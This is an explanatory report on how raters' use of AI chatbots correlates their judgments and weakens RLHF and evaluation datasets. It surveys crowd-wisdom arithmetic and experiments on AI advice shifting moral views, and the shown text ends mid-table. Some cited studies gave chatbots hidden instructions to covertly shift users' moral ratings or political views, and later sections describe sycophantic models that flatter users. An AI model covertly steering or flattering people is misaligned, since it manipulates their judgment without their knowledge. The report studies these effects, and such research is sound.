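# Keeping human raters' judgments independent when most people use AI

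## Why a pool of raters needs independent verdicts

AI developers pay human raters, also called annotators, to judge, compare or label cases and the outputs of AI systems. A developer combines many raters' verdicts into one dataset and uses it to train or test a model. All the raters who contribute to that dataset are its rater pool. Some of the questions they answer have a checkable answer, such as whether a summary leaves out a fact. Others are moral, such as whether a chatbot should help someone hide a debt from a spouse, or which of two replies to a user who plans to break with a parent is better. These moral questions have no answer key, which is part of the reason developers ask many people.

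The best-known use of such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting what raters would prefer. The developer then adjusts the LLM until its answers score higher. Raters see only a tiny part of what the finished chatbot will write, and the reward model's predictions replace their judgment for the rest, so a mistake it learned from their verdicts affects conversations that no rater ever saw. Developers also use verdicts to evaluate models, for instance when they release a new version because raters preferred its answers to the old one's.

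A pool is more reliable than one person because people err in different directions and their errors partly cancel. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which departs from the intended meaning in a consistent way. Adding raters averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error. If many raters take advice from the same few AI systems, some of the random error that used to differ from person to person becomes common to all of them.

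A rater's verdict is independent when no shared influence makes its errors coincide with those of other raters. Independent raters can still agree. When two people reach the same correct answer on their own, the developer learns something from the second verdict that the first left uncertain.

### How AI reaches the verdict

In-task AI use means asking a chatbot for an opinion on a case while rating it. Two raters who do this on the same case will often get similar answers, and when those answers are wrong, both raters will lean toward the same mistake.

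The task itself can also show raters model output, such as two answers to compare, a suggested label to confirm, or an AI-written critique beside the text. Raters break no rule by reading it, and everyone who rates the item reads the same words. Some of this is unavoidable in RLHF, because raters are judging model output. But the output also frames the question, and a rater who has never thought about the case reads the model's reasons before forming their own.

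A rater's AI exposure also matters, meaning how much they use AI outside the rating task, for what purposes, and with which systems. Someone who has discussed family quarrels with a chatbot for two years brings to the task any habits of judgment they picked up from those conversations. Using AI during the task shifts the verdict on the item at hand, but exposure may shift verdicts on every item of a certain kind, and banning chatbots during work doesn't prevent that.

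*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in forecasting, calls such assistance a new form of social influence because many individuals privately consult a single authoritative source that is always available. Unlike colleagues who have discussed a case, two raters in different countries who privately ask the same chatbot the same question don't know that their verdicts share an origin, and neither does the developer.

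### What a crowd gains from disagreement

Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i answers xᵢ, and the average answer is x̄. The diversity prediction theorem is the identity

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. This follows from writing each person's error, xᵢ − θ, as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ), squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. If the truth is 10 and two people answer 6 and 16, their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Each answer lies 5 away from the mean of 11, so the diversity is 25 and the crowd's squared error is 1.

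The identity holds for any set of numbers, however people arrived at them. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2025) uses it to derive a working rule that influence improves a crowd when the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of diversity. Evidence that AI advice makes each rater better is therefore not enough to show that it makes the pool better.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran the classic experiment on that loss in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into twelve sessions of twelve, each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Students earned money for answers within 40 percent of the truth and more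 for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with the others. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and every member's estimates from all earlier rounds for the remaining two.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues calculated this error from the logarithms of the estimates, because a minority of people guess far too high and pull up the ordinary average. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. On a scale from 0, where the true value lies outside all twelve estimates, to 6, where it is exactly in the middle, seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point.

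In the experiment, influence changed the collective error only slightly and, if anything, made the averages more accurate. The harm is to an outside observer who sees twelve people nearly agree and takes their agreement as evidence. A developer looking at a rater pool is in that position. The influence in the experiment was also very mild, since participants saw only numbers, while a chatbot usually gives arguments too.

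### The effective number of raters

How much a pool loses depends on the error correlation ρ, the degree to which two raters err in the same direction on the same item. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each of n verdicts has error variance σ² (the average squared error of someone who errs upward as much as downward) and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

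σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With ρ = 0 this is the familiar σ²/n. With any positive ρ, the average is only as precise as one from a smaller number of fully independent raters of the same individual accuracy. That smaller number is the effective number of raters:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand raters count for no more than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar bounds for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports results for repeated judgments of each item by the same LLM. For the model whose judgments were most correlated, going from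 ten judgments to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

The best measurements concern panels of AI judges, which developers use as a cheap substitute for human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and scored them against the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight models on a preference benchmark, which makes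 them worth 3.51 independent judges.

Human pools do better, though their labels are also correlated. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which by the formula means a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate is rough because it samples from the total counts for each item instead of following individual annotators. It also includes correlation that arises because some items are hard for everybody.

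### Twenty-five raters and one AI

A small example shows how advice can improve every rater and still make the pool worse. Twenty-five raters score an item. Unaided, each has an error variance of 1, and their errors are independent. They all consult the same AI, which is considerably more accurate, with an error variance of 0.25, and whose error is unrelated to theirs. Each rater then reports the midpoint between their own view and the AI's. The midpoint keeps the arithmetic simple, but how far real people move toward AI advice has to be measured in experiments.

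Halving an error divides its variance by four. Each rater's new error variance is therefore 1/4 + 0.25/4 = 0.3125, less than a third of what it was. In the average of the pool, the raters' own errors still cancel, but the AI's error is the same in all 25 verdicts and does not:

without AI: 1/25 = 0.04

with AI: 0.25/25 + 0.0625 = 0.0725

The correlation between any two raters is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2. The 25 aided raters are therefore worth 25/5.8, or about 4.3, independent raters of the same individual accuracy. Measured in unaided raters, the pool is worth 1/0.0725, or about 13.8, so the developer has paid for 25 raters and lost the value of about 11. The theorem gives the same result. Average individual error fell by 0.6875, from 1 to 0.3125, but diversity fell by 0.72, from 0.96 to 0.24, so the pool's error rose by 0.0325.

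| Raters in the pool | Variance of the average, no AI | Variance of the average, half weight on the AI | Effective number with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3125 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1125 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 3.75 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.0725 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 4.8 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.0625 | 5 |

Using the AI lowers the error of the pool's average when there are fewer than 12 raters and raises it when there are more. A rater who cares only about their own accuracy would rely on the AI even more, giving it the 80 percent weight that minimizes individual error. If all 25 raters did this, each rater's error would fall to 0.2, but the error of their average would rise to 0.1616. ρ would be 0.8, and the pool would be worth 1.2 independent raters. A developer that pays raters for individual accuracy therefore gives them a reason to make the pool less informative.

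The loss comes from counting the AI's opinion 25 times. Its error variance of 0.25 makes the AI worth four unaided raters. If a developer collected 25 unaided verdicts and added the AI's answer once, with the weight of four people, the average would have a variance of 1/29, or 0.0345, which is lower than either figure above. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the same two arrangements, an AI that advises people and a procedure that combines human and AI verdicts given separately. In its model too, which arrangement is better depends on relative skill. Where the AI is more accurate than the human, even someone poor at telling good advice from bad can do better by accepting it freely.

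The result depends heavily on two assumptions, and one of them is the quality of the AI. When raters give the AI half the weight, using it helps as long as its error variance is less than three times that of the pool's unaided average. A better AI therefore keeps helping in larger pools. With an error variance of 0.05, it would stop helping at 60 raters.

The other assumption is that unaided raters share no errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, which is within Kohli's rough range for people, the unaided average of 25 would have a variance of 0.136, and AI use would lower it to 0.0965 because the AI's error would dilute the shared human one. This reduction depends on the AI not sharing the human error, and models trained on human writing and verdicts may well share it. Raters who consulted different AI systems would have less in common than in the example, but perhaps not much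 less, because the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each paired judges from different companies.

### Why it matters with one rater per item

Developers often collect only one or a few verdicts per item. In the table, a single assisted rater has an error variance of 0.3125, compared with 1 for a single unaided rater, so AI use is better when the verdict is used only for a decision about that item.

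But a reward model fits a common pattern to all items instead of learning each one separately, so it averages verdicts on similar items much as a pool averages verdicts on one. Suppose 25 raters each judge a different case of the same kind, such as whether a chatbot should tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings. If the AI errs in the same direction on all 25, the arithmetic is the same as in the example, and what the model learns about white lies has an error variance of 0.0725, compared with 0.04 for unaided raters. With 10,000 such cases, the error variance is 0.0625 with the AI and 0.0001 without it.

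If the AI's errors were independent from case to case, they would cancel across cases and the advice would only help. Let r be the share of the AI's error variance that recurs across cases. With one verdict per case, AI use does harm once the number of cases of that kind exceeds 1 + 11/r. This threshold is 12 cases when all of the error recurs and 111 when only a tenth does, which is still small compared with a training dataset.

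There is some evidence that LLM errors recur. In Kohli's test, half of the wrong labels on items that all nine judges got wrong were "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5 percent of the correct labels. A dataset built on advice from those models would have taught its reader to see too many contradictions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines how such a pattern affects a reward model. It argues that neural networks often tolerate substantial random label corruption with only moderate loss, but that systematic noise introduces a directional error that standard training does not remove, and that the bias can be correlated across raters who share conditions and exposure. It illustrates this with the Bradley-Terry model, the usual link between scores and choices, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function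 of the difference between their scores. If a shared bias moves that probability from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward model that fits the data exactly will score A about 0.12 higher than B, although unbiased raters would have been indifferent. Training then pushes the LLM toward whatever distinguishes A from B.

Simulations support this. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) corrupted the human ratings used to train a system that combines scores from several AI judges. With random noise in 30 percent of the data, the system still explained more than half of the variance in preferences. Systematic shifts and compressed scales did more damage, lowering the figure to below 40 percent when half the data was contaminated. Because the contamination levels differ, the two figures indicate which errors do more damage but not how much more. Training may also amplify a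 slight bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the dataset behind four reward models and found signs that such models may turn subtle artifacts in the data into stronger preferences than people have.

### When influence makes a crowd better

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that it is valuable to collect estimates without social influence. Others disagree, and have good experiments to support their view. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports one that he had published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola the year before. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. In the decentralized condition, 40 people formed a network in which everyone had the same number of neighbors. Each person gave an estimate, then twice saw the average of their neighbors'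 estimates and revised their own. In the centralized condition, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralized networks, the spread of estimates shrank by 43 percent, as one would expect from Lorenz's experiment, but individual error also fell by 23 percent and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. The control groups' mean did not improve. Becker attributes the gain to people with better first estimates revising them less, which moved the average toward those who knew more. He also argues that Lorenz's groups were too few and too small to show a gain of this size.

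Groups in the centralized networks did not reliably become more accurate. They followed the person at the center. When that person's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth, the error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43 percent, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19 percent.

A chatbot that most raters consult is the hub of a centralized network. In the example of the 25 raters, the pool's average is one half the AI's view plus one half the mean of the raters' own views. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for a group with one dominant member, and argues that centralization can help in some cases. When first estimates have a long tail of overestimates, those few errors dominate a plain average, and giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person will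 more often than not bring the average closer to the truth. In the paper's reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, centralized influence reduced error where the first estimates had heavy tails and increased it where they did not.

Most rating tasks can't produce such tails. One of Lorenz's participants gave answers a thousand times larger than anyone else's, apparently by confusing meters with kilometers. A rater who chooses between two answers or scores one from 1 to 7 can't make an error that large. The defense of centralization therefore applies poorly to rater pools.

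The gain Becker found for decentralized groups has limits. His second experiment, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce the improvement in the group's mean, although individuals became more accurate. The gain also depends on accurate people being the stubborn ones, which they tend to be when making numerical estimates. Many rating verdicts, however, are answers to yes-or-no questions. For those, his review of the literature found that confidence goes with accuracy only when the majority is already right, so discussion may entrench a wrong majority.

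*Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the point about stubbornness. In its model, everyone starts with an estimate and yields to others to some degree, and the group's final answer is an average of the starting estimates, weighted toward those who yield less. If everyone's bias has the same sign, the group does best when all the weight goes to the least biased member. This result doesn't by itself justify letting a very good AI dominate, because the calculation takes each member's bias as known, which in practice means measuring it on tasks with known answers. A chatbot that answers each rater separately also receives no information about the other raters' conclusions, so it holds its position whether it is right or wrong.

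Exchange can make a group's beliefs less accurate even when people share evidence instead of conclusions. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 ideal reasoners trying to work out which of two states of the world was true. Each started with one piece of evidence of known quality, met others, passed on its best evidence, and updated by Bayes' rule. Their beliefs converged on the truth when they met at random and could exchange a lot. But when they preferred to meet others who already thought alike, a greater capacity for exchange made their beliefs less accurate, because those who had started out wrong mostly gave each other more evidence for the wrong answer, and the population split into opposed camps.

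Even then, exchange almost always left the population somewhat better off than no exchange, so the finding is that the population gained less than it could have. For rater pools, this suggests that access to more arguments doesn't protect judgments if the arguments are selected to fit what the rater already believes. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user would select arguments this way, although the simulation doesn't include one.

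### Moral questions

All of this arithmetic relies on a true value θ, and a developer may not have one for a moral question. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that variation among human labels is not always removable noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that RLHF data can contain unresolved normative disagreement and that some tasks may have no single correct preference. If one rater thinks a chatbot should tell a grieving user a comforting falsehood and another thinks it should not, perhaps neither is mistaken.

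The developer then has to decide what the pool is for. If the aim is to find the best answer to the moral question, assuming there is one, everything above still applies, except that nobody can compute the errors and any estimate of ρ has to come from indirect signs. If the aim is to learn how public opinion divides, the disagreement measured by the theorem's diversity term is the result the developer wants, rather than a means of cancelling error.

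Shared advice does more damage to that second aim. Suppose that half the public is at +1 on some question and half at −1, and that the AI's answer is +0.5. Raters who give that answer half the weight report +0.75 and −0.25. The average has moved from 0 to 0.25 and the distance between the camps has halved, and adding more raters would not reverse either change. If the AI's answer were +1.2, the second camp would report +0.1. On a yes-or-no task they would then answer yes, so an evenly divided public would produce a unanimous pool. Lorenz and colleagues supposed that herding is even more pronounced for opinions without a correct answer, though they did not test it.

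AI doesn't always distort a rater's judgment when it changes their mind. A chatbot may mention a consideration that the rater had overlooked and would endorse on reflection, and then the second verdict represents that rater better than the first. But the verdicts are still not independent if one system brings up the same consideration with every rater and leaves out the same others. The developer then learns what people think after hearing that selection, and 25 such verdicts are poor evidence of what they would think after hearing a different one.

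Raters' exposure to AI outside work is a harder problem. If chatbots have moved the public's average from 0 to 0.25, then raters whose verdicts average 0.25 represent the public accurately, and a pool with no AI exposure would not. But those verdicts also carry the position of earlier models into the next model's training. The developer should correct for this if it wants to check the model against judgments that earlier models did not help form, but not if it wants the model to match people's present views.

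## How far AI advice moves moral judgments

In the example of the 25 raters, everyone moved halfway toward the AI's answer. In experiments, many people follow AI advice about the specific moral case they are judging, even though people hold moral views firmly and often think machines are unfit to judge such things. Experiments on everyday chatbot use are rarer. A large one from 2026 found a very small effect, but on an economic question.

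### Advice on the case at hand

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 members of an online panel whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read a short transcript in which someone asks for advice on sacrificing one person to save five. The replies came from ChatGPT in December 2022, when it sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers varied whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

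When ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, 70 percent of people said that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 27 percent when it argued against. When it gave its recommendation without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, and the effect of leaving out the argument could easily be chance. The moral advisor had about the same influence as ChatGPT. People rated advice with an argument as more plausible but followed it no more often. Krügel and colleagues infer that people use advice to escape a hard choice and justify it to themselves afterwards.

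No group in this experiment answered without advice, so it can't measure how far the advice moved anyone from an unaided view. But the gap between the two directions of advice means at least 43 percent of participants (54 percent without the argument) would have given the opposite verdict if the advice had gone the other way.

These approval rates are enough to estimate the correlation between raters' verdicts. Suppose every rater gets the same advice on an item, and the chatbot is equally likely to advise either way. The covariance between two raters' verdicts is then the variance of the approval rate, (0.70 − 0.27)²/4, or 0.046. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of about 0.25, so the correlation is about 0.19, close to the 0.2 in the example. For advice without an argument, it is about 0.29. A pool of any size would be worth at most 5.4 independent raters at a correlation of 0.19,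 and 3.4 at 0.29.

These figures are probably on the high side. They come from one extreme dilemma, and the analysis includes only people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, which will have excluded some who paid no attention to the advice.

People also change moral judgments they have already made. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 130 adults judge two trolley dilemmas and then showed them a ChatGPT argument for the opposite side. Afterward, 32 percent reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37 percent in the other. People who were less confident at the start were more likely to reverse, but trust in AI and previous experience with LLMs did not predict who would.

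Some people who change their minds after talking to an AI might have done so anyway. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 percent of participants who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion on the topic, but so did 31 percent of those who talked to a balanced one.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of an AI and a human majority on moral judgments. It adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors give wrong answers in front of one real participant. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas. One group heard answers from six actors on a video call, another heard them from a robotic voice, and a third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against ordinary moral opinion.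 A control group judged alone. The voice was a recording that a researcher played, but participants believed it was an AI.

On the researchers' index, a lower score means more conformity. Scores were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but the groups, with about 40 people each, may have been too small to detect a modest real difference.

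Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the group with actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent in the group whose AI gave reasons. People often went along with the actors in public but kept their own view, while their spoken and written answers almost always matched after they heard the AI. Raters usually work alone, so a dataset would pick up the AI's influence much more than public conformity to other people.

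Giving reasons made a difference here but not in the trolley experiment, possibly because the robotic voice kept giving answers that most participants found wrong. In interviews, several people who had heard no reasons dismissed the voice as badly trained or soulless. In the trolley experiment, Krügel and colleagues gave each person a single piece of advice on a dilemma where both answers have defenders. People may accept advice without reasons when either answer seems defensible, but want reasons when the advice offends them.

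### Two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants discussed four of the wrongs with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. In the discussions of the wrongs, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5.

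Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Those it tried to raise went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people contributed to these figures. The further change over the two weeks could easily have been due to chance in both directions, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger.

The design also makes persuasion hard to separate from regression to the mean. People who give a high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot argued for a change in the same direction. In the control condition, ratings that started above 5 also fell over the two weeks, while ratings in the persuasion condition did not change significantly, so the gap between them narrowed. The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger, because control ratings hardly changed during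 the session.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such shifts last. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers used the answers to calculate one score for how strongly each person leaned toward rules and another for how strongly they leaned toward consequences.

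Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it promoted and left the other roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, about 72 percent of the shift toward rules and 81 percent of the shift toward consequences remained. Some of this persistence may be due to memory, since people saw the same dilemmas each time.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbot also influenced judgments on questions participants had not discussed with it. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies, including compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot strengthened their leaning toward rules, and people who leaned more strongly toward rules rated almost all the policies less favorably. The link between leaning and ratings is a correlation, so the evidence that the chatbot affected policy views is weaker than the evidence that it shifted the leaning. If the link is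 causal, a conversation about one kind of case can affect judgments about quite different ones.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the question and made sure people received the AI's opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose what to talk about. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform built for the experiment, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation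 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. That effect is indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers measured this second effect immediately after the conversation, so we don't know how much of it would have lasted.

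One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When it did come up, the relevant sentences had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The rarity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the people the chatbot argued with moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot the most openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they moved no further.

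### From these experiments to ordinary use

The experiment is good evidence against the common worry that a chatbot able to persuade people in a laboratory could quietly change its users' minds on a subject they rarely raise. It is weaker evidence about moral views, because basic income is an economic policy and the chatbot had to work its opinion into conversations about something else. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding has raised the moral question themselves and wants an answer, so they will read the whole reply attentively, as people did in the open conversation.

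How often this happens is uncertain. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but that category doesn't isolate personal moral questions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Tailored to you* that relationship advice is an increasingly popular use of AI. They also cite research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on relationships, careers and health after a 20-minute conversation.

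However, ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to change their users' minds. The chatbots in Hong Kong and in the GPT-4o experiments had a side to promote, so we can't assume that ordinary chatbots have effects of the same size. The trolley experiment was closer to ordinary use in this respect, because ChatGPT was answering a plain question. But participants read someone else's exchange instead of asking for themselves, and by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the results, ChatGPT recognized the dilemma and no longer took a side. Still, the researchers doubt that chatbots will recognize every moral question hidden in an everyday decision.

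Without such an instruction, chatbots often side with the person they are talking to. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites tests in which models tended to protect the user's self-image and affirm both sides of moral conflicts. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which flattering advice made people less willing to act for someone else's benefit.

In their own experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, which is closer to ordinary use than most experiments. But they measured outcomes such as closeness to the AI and willingness to disclose personal information. A similar experiment that recorded moral verdicts before and after the conversations would be much more useful for judging rater pools.

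### A shifted average and a narrower spread

Shared advice can move a pool's average and also bring the raters closer together, as in the example of the 25 raters. Lyu and colleagues did not set out to test for this narrowing, but they report the figures needed to look for it. For each group, the table gives figures for the leaning that its chatbot promoted.

| Leaning promoted | | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
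|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward rules | Mean | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Toward consequences | Mean | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The averages moved far, but people disagreed about as much as before, or more. Perhaps some changed their judgments a lot and others hardly at all. For a developer this is worse than the halfway model, because the shared error enters the average while the raters' own errors stay as large as they were. The pool of raters would also look as divided as one that had never used AI.

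In some experiments, a chatbot argued against each person's own view, a design that pushes supporters and opponents toward each other. These experiments can't settle how far a chatbot would move people's moral judgments in one direction if it gave everyone the same opinion.

Evidence from ordinary use is thin. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyzed a year of conversations from 167,062 users of a site offering free access to ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when the site switched to new model versions, but when the researchers followed individual heavy users, the decline on their main measure fell just short of statistical significance. They call the evidence preliminary.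 The study also measured what people write about rather than their judgments, and two people with opposite views on abortion may use much the same concepts.

Qiu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how views could converge, which applies directly to rater pools. In the model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, as it would when learning from their verdicts, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. Everyone treats what they hear as new evidence, even though some of it repeats their own earlier opinion. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group never settles on the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. The result assumes that nobody discounts the repetition. It also assumes that the weights don't shrink as the group grows, and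 the researchers concede that they may.

Other work gives reasons to expect that AI will narrow people's moral views, but doesn't measure whether it does. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' moral advice with human judgments on real dilemmas. The models matched people where people largely agreed, but where people were divided, the models missed much of the diversity and relied on a narrower set of values. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research from several fields and argue that LLMs risk standardizing language and reasoning.

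There are also reasons to expect less convergence. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites a finding that different models agree poorly on everyday dilemmas, so people who use different systems may get different advice. The nine LLM judges described earlier, whose errors were highly correlated, had a task with much clearer answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models gave fairly stable verdicts when the wording of a dilemma changed slightly, but often changed their verdict when the story was told from another person's point of view. Two sides of a family quarrel could therefore consult the same chatbot and both feel vindicated, which would keep their views apart. Raters get less of this protection during the task, because those who paste in the same item also paste in the same point of view.

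### What a ban during work leaves in place

A ban on chatbots during work, if raters obey it, removes advice on the item being rated, the kind with the largest measured effects. It does not prevent influence from outside work. Most of the shift that Lyu and colleagues produced remained two weeks after a single round of discussions, so a rater who discussed a similar case with a chatbot at home may still be influenced by its reasoning in a session where nobody uses AI.

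Whether this matters depends on the size of the shared shift and on how many verdicts the developer averages. If AI moves everyone's view by b standard deviations in the same direction, it adds b² to the error variance of the average, measured in units of one rater's variance. Chance differences among n independent raters add 1/n, so the two are equal when n is 1/b². That is about 865 raters for a shift as large as the one from eight weeks of covert argument, and about 8 for a shift as large as the one from the open conversation. In the GPT-4o experiment, the shifts that remained after two weeks were between 0.7 and 0.9 of the original standard deviation, large enough to add more error than chance differences among three raters.

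A shift of 0.034 would therefore hardly matter in a pool of 25. But a reward model averages over thousands of similar cases, and there even a shift this small would be larger than the chance error.

No experiment described here followed people through more than eight weeks of persuasion, while many raters have used chatbots for years. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect building up, but they covered only one policy, which the chatbot seldom mentioned. The value of b for moral views is unknown for people who have asked a chatbot for advice for years.

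## Restricting AI use while people rate

A developer that wants raters to judge each item without AI advice on it can ask them not to use AI, threaten to dismiss them, make AI harder to use or watch them work. In experiments, requests and obstacles reduced AI use but did not end it. Stricter measures, such as a supervised room, come mainly from examinations and laboratories. Nearly all the evidence concerns written answers, while raters often give a verdict with a single click.

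### How many people use AI when nobody stops them

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) give an early estimate of AI use among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words. To detect AI-written summaries, they trained a classifier on older human summaries and on summaries by ChatGPT. Of 46 new summaries by 44 workers, the classifier labeled 21 as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50 percent, and 15 at a threshold of 98 percent. These counts are the source of the often quoted range of 33 to 46 percent. With so few summaries, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 61 percent, and the task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

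In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open questions. In July and August 2025, they gave it to 250 Americans in five conditions, some on Mechanical Turk and some on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research.

| Condition | Platform | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
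| 10-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
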